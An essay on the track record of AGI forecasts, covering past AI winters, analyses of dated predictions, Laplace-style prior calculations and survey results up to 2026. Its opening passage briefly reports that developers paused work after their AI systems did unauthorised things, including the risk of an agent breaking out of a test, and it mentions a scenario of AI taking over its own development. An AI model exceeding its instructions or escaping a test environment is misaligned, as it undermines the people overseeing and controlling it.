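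The earlier AI winters lasted years and came after systems did less than their makers promised. In 2026 the developers themselves stopped for weeks because their systems were doing things that nobody had authorised. An agent has to be fairly capable before there is a risk of it breaking out of a test.

The pauses are not evidence for AGI. Computer viruses also spread where nobody wants them, and a system that can't be trusted to stay within its instructions is less useful for most jobs. But the pauses are not a sign that progress had stopped, either.

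Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in the same week as the Riemann announcement. In early December, Altman said that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He was on stage with Amazon's cloud-computing chief as their companies announced a larger partnership.

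An AI winter could still come in the way Krishna described, if the data centres fail to earn back what they cost. The stock market fell sharply in November, according to *AI #196*. Investors can lose patience even with a technology that works, as they did with railways in the 1840s.

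## How AGI forecasts have fared, and what that says about today's

People have forecast AGI since the 1950s, and critics of today's forecasts often point out that every date so far has been wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018 and mentions 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972.

The failure of every AGI forecast whose date has passed is limited evidence against today's forecasts. Until AGI exists, all such forecasts will have been wrong, however close it may be. At the end of 1902, everyone who had predicted powered flight by then had also been wrong, yet the Wright brothers flew within a year. The failures do show that many earlier forecasters were too optimistic, but that counts against today's forecasts only if today's forecasters are making the same mistakes.

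### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such mistakes in 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range, or the year to which someone assigned a 50% chance. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean the thirtieth year or any time before it.

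The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster made them. This fits an old joke that AGI is always twenty years away. That distance is convenient because it is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough that nobody can check the date for most of a career. The data did not support a rival theory, that people predict AGI will arrive just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

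They also concluded that experts' predictions seemed no different from anyone else's, since 34% of them put AGI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of non-experts' predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, so the newer ones probably had the same faults.

Both conclusions had problems. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the data had never sorted people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. One possible entry was "expert authority", which mostly meant that an expert had given no reasons, so they counted experts who used a model as non-experts. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong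 and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. People who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference does not mean that AGI researchers know something the others don't. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this kind of selection makes experts' predictions decades too early.

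The comparison with failed predictions had a subtler flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an imaginary case. In a version with small numbers, three people predict AGI in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one expecting it in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three 10-year predictions, two 20-year ones and one 30-year one. Because short predictions fail first, the failed predictions are shorter on average than the whole set, even though the forecasters' habits never changed. If the failed predictions in the real data look like the whole set, the habits must have changed. The resemblance is therefore no reason to think that newer forecasts repeat the old errors.

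A direct comparison of old and new forecasts is better evidence. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after researchers removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that were not really about general AI, and added some that were missing. Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar times until general AI. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic. All six gave times shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

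The clustering is weaker after the corrections but still there, with 36% of the predictions in Armstrong's new count falling 10 to 25 years ahead. This does not prove that forecasters were choosing a safe distance. Someone who has no idea how hard a problem is can reasonably say "perhaps twenty years", work on it for ten years without success, and then reasonably say the same thing again.

The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its forecasts came from the founders of the field, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, as you would expect if people with startling views are more eager to publish them.

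Armstrong and Sotala's best argument, which does not depend on the data, is that people forecasting the arrival of AGI get too little feedback to improve. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but an AGI forecaster may never get it.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", work that can be done by adding people and money, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. People can often predict how long grind will take. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. The example looks even better after the surprise of November 2026.

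This distinction affects how much confidence to place in the dates that today's laboratory leaders give. Altman's claim to know how to build AGI implies that only engineering work remains. If he is right, AGI dates should be about as reliable as those of other large engineering projects, which are often late but rarely by decades. Sutskever thinks an important idea is missing, in which case nobody's date, including his own, deserves much confidence.

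### Why the optimism recurs

A lack of feedback explains why forecasts are unreliable, but not why so many of the famous ones were too early. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) attributes this error to four mistaken assumptions about intelligence.

One mistake is the founders' inference that any progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence, which Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. Journalists and companies described Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as first steps or as steps towards general intelligence. A reply to Mitchell on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that GPT-3 really was a step, because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. The objection has held up, since developers went on to build much more general systems with GPT-3's methods, while Deep Blue's methods led to little beyond better chess programs. The mistake is to assume that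 a method will work on other tasks before anyone has tried it on them.

People also wrongly assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Moravec pointed out that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Perception feels easy because evolution has refined it for so long that people don't notice the work involved. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell thinks he vastly underestimated how much happens in that second. The assumption still misleads people in 2026, when a model that does research-level mathematics also fails more than half of a set of office tasks.

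The third assumption is built into the names researchers choose. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead other people and himself. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell found the same problem in benchmarks. When models beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines said that AI understood language better than people, although the benchmark tested only a few limited skills. Terms such as "reasoning model" and "research intern" could mislead people in the same way.

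Finally, Mitchell objects to the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body. Her objection is the least convincing of her four explanations for failed forecasts. Expert systems failed mainly because their rules were incomplete and hard to maintain, and LLMs have since become far more general without bodies.

Assumptions like these may recur, but the technology and the promises have been different each time.

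| Period | Main method | Promise | Obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1974 | Search guided by rules of thumb; perceptrons | Machines able to do any work a man can do, by 1980 | Combinatorial explosion; no good way to train networks with several layers | First AI winter |
| 1980 to 1987 | Expert systems | Mostly profitable advice on one subject | Missing common sense; costly upkeep of rules | Second AI winter, though many systems stayed in use |
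| 2012 to 2019 | Deep neural networks | Self-driving cars by about 2020; no more need to train radiologists | Rare situations outside the training data | Missed dates, but no winter |
| 2020 to 2026 | LLMs, later with reinforcement learning | AGI, mostly between 2026 and 2035 | Continual learning and reliability, so far | Undecided |

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that the main methods of the two winter periods each had a limit that can be stated mathematically. It distinguishes whether a system can represent the right answer, whether it can learn that answer from a limited number of examples, and whether anyone can train the system in a practical amount of time. For example, perceptrons could not represent some answers, and nobody could yet train the deeper networks that could. The paper treats these limits as only part of the explanation, alongside bad management and exaggerated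 promises.

Nobody has proved that LLMs have a comparable limit that would keep them from AGI, which is mildly encouraging for optimists. But a limit can exist for years before anyone finds it. Minsky and Papert published their proofs more than a decade after Rosenblatt began work on the perceptron.

In the table, the founders' wave is the only earlier one in which leading researchers publicly promised human-level machines within a generation and then clearly failed. One precedent is reason for caution, but it does not show that every such promise fails.

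### What seventy years of failure are worth

Some forecasters try to calculate how much the failures should count. They usually start with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. For AGI, forecasters can treat each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial, and every trial so far has failed.

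Let *p* be the chance you would have given the first trial before it happened. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

The calculation works as if you had started with one imaginary success and 1/*p* − 1 imaginary failures, or one of each if *p* is 1/2. After *n* real failures, the imaginary success is one result out of *n* + 1/*p*, so the next trial has a 1 in *n* + 1/*p* chance of success. The chance of failure is 1 minus that. Multiplying the chances of failure for the next *m* trials and subtracting the product from 1 gives the formula.

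By 2026 there had been 70 failed years. For the next ten years:

- With *p* = 1/2, the chance of AGI is 10/81, or about 12%.
- With *p* = 1/300, it is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

The first choice is hard to defend because it implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. With *p* = 1/300, they should have expected a 50% chance within about 300 years.

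Under the formula, how much past failures count against present claims depends on the starting estimate. Someone who expected quick success and started with *p* = 1/2 would, after seventy failures, lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. Someone who expected the work to take centuries and started with *p* = 1/300 would lower it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A very low estimate from this method therefore comes mainly from the starting assumption.

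#### Years or effort?

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. A year of research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and very slow computers, so it may make more sense to count a fixed amount of researchers' work as a trial, rather than a calendar year. If the next decade contains as much work as all the decades so far, *m* equals *n*, and with *p* = 1/2 the chance of success is about 50% instead of 12%.

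The history is the same in both cases, but the formula depends largely on how the number of future trials compares with the number of past ones. Ten more years would add a seventh to the time people have spent on AI, while the next decade's work, on this assumption, would double the total effort. If the next decade contained nine times as much effort as all previous decades combined, the chance would be about 90%.

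The companies' spending has been growing so fast that effort will quite likely double within ten years. But the formula assumes that each unit of effort has the same chance of success, whoever does the work and whatever they try. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, ten thousand people working on larger versions of the same model may not count as ten thousand separate attempts. And *p* = 1/2 is even less plausible for units of effort than for years, because it gives the first small unit, in 1956, an even chance of producing AGI.

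Davidson (2021) developed this method for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With 64 years without AGI and *p* = 1/2, he got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. When he counted years of researchers' work instead of calendar years, the figure rose to 71%.

To find a better value for *p*, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects had taken. For example, he listed 11 ambitious advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He also estimated that fewer than one invention per century affects work as much as AGI would. He settled on a chance of 1/300 for the first year and thought anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, but he called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

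He then adjusted *p* to suit each kind of trial. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% if the trials were years, 8% if they were increases in researchers' total work, and 15% if they were increases in computing power. He combined these estimates, giving an initial 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got about 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. The more realistic values of *p* lowered all the estimates, but they still varied almost fourfold depending on the kind of trial.

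Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's model, notes that his choice of comparable projects greatly affects the result. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the guide argued that it makes no sense to give a "first trial" of AGI research a probability, and that the model is useless. The objection has some force, since nobody could have built AGI in 1956 by trying harder or being luckier. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's.

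A more serious limitation, which Davidson pointed out himself, is that the model ignores how close anyone is to building AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low. With years as trials and *p* = 1/300, the chance for the next decade is 2.6% whether the best existing system is a checkers program or Astra. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who has heard nothing about AI since 1956, but anyone who knows about the progress since then should adjust it.

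### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about how AI would perform on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for numerical predictions about AI. It then measures their accuracy, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

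In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

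Sceptics have misjudged the pace of AI too. In mid-2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and thought the cycle of AI booms and winters would probably continue. OpenAI released ChatGPT about eighteen months later, and there had been no AI winter by the end of 2026. She was right that such systems had taken longer than people once promised, but the past delay was a poor guide to how soon they would arrive.

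Forecasters can expect machines to do whole jobs sooner than they will, as Hinton did with radiology, and still underestimate their test scores. Because a benchmark is fixed, developers can work directly on the skills it measures. AGI also requires skills that it doesn't measure, and tests may capture less of what people do than their designers hope. The recent record is therefore good evidence that experts' forecasts of test results have been too cautious, but only moderate evidence that their dates for AGI are too late.

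### What forecasters expect now

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the years in which respondents put the chance at 50%:

| Survey | 50% date | Years ahead |
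|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The latest answer is within Armstrong and Sotala's range of 16 to 25 years, but the predicted date in these surveys moved 19 years earlier over eight years. If AGI were always twenty years away, as the old joke goes, the date would have moved one year later every year. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers also put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 10%, according to Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues.

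Forecasts vary greatly with the wording of the question. In the latest survey, the 50% date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for when they could take over every occupation was 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. The respondents do not seem to have had one settled forecast in mind, and quoting only 2042 makes them sound surer than they were.

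The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026. Its demanding standard for AGI required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

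People often leave out the condition when they quote these dates. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and AGI becomes more likely than not only after that. This estimate is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

In late July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, a test of what pronouns refer to and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The "general AI system" question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

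In 2023, forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 2026, but the forecast has since moved later. The date may be slipping because nobody has run the tests, rather than because forecasters think AI has slowed down. Each part of the test looks fairly easy by the standards of 2026, but somebody has to show that one system can pass all of them under the stated conditions, and no company has much reason to do so.

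Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, heads the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his median date for AGI was 2029 in early 2022, and 2027 from the end of that year until January 2025. One of these forecasts was for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. By November 2025 he was saying around 2030. In April 2026 he and two colleagues estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which points to earlier dates than METR's original trend did.

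Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately gives a 50% chance that such an AI would take less than ten years to do even half of those jobs in practice, since companies would have to adapt it to each job and regulators would have to allow it. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give dates a decade apart if one is forecasting when AI will be able to do these jobs and the other when it will actually be doing them.

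| Forecast | What has to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | AGI (he had earlier used 99% of fully remote jobs) | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes harder tests, one of them with a robot | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
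| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |

The dated forecasts in the table all predate Astra's release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. After ChatGPT's release, the AI Impacts date moved 12 years earlier between two surveys. If researchers react the same way this time, they will probably give earlier dates in the next round.

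A small poll from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would by late 2031.

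This is far earlier than 2042, but "a wide range of tasks" is a much lower standard than "every task", and 103 people are too few to show how much opinion has moved. Oddly, more respondents said that AGI exists (22.3%) than said that current methods are enough to build it (19.4%). Another 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, a smaller share than the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling would be enough, though the questions differed.

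Whether a forecast has failed can depend on the definition of AGI. Mitchell quotes Shane Legg's 2008 prediction that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first language models, could call it correct, while IBM would call it wrong.

Definitions explain some of the disagreement about the future, but not all of it. Wording alone moved the AI Impacts date by 56 years among respondents from the same sample. But Kokotajlo's definition, based on remote jobs, and the Institute's, based on non-physical occupations, describe fairly similar machines, and their dates are still about twenty years apart. Some of that gap comes from the Institute's higher standard, which requires that AI beat strong professionals in every such occupation and that most of a panel agree it has. Much of the rest probably comes from disagreement about whether the rapid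 progress METR measured in software will carry over to other kinds of work.
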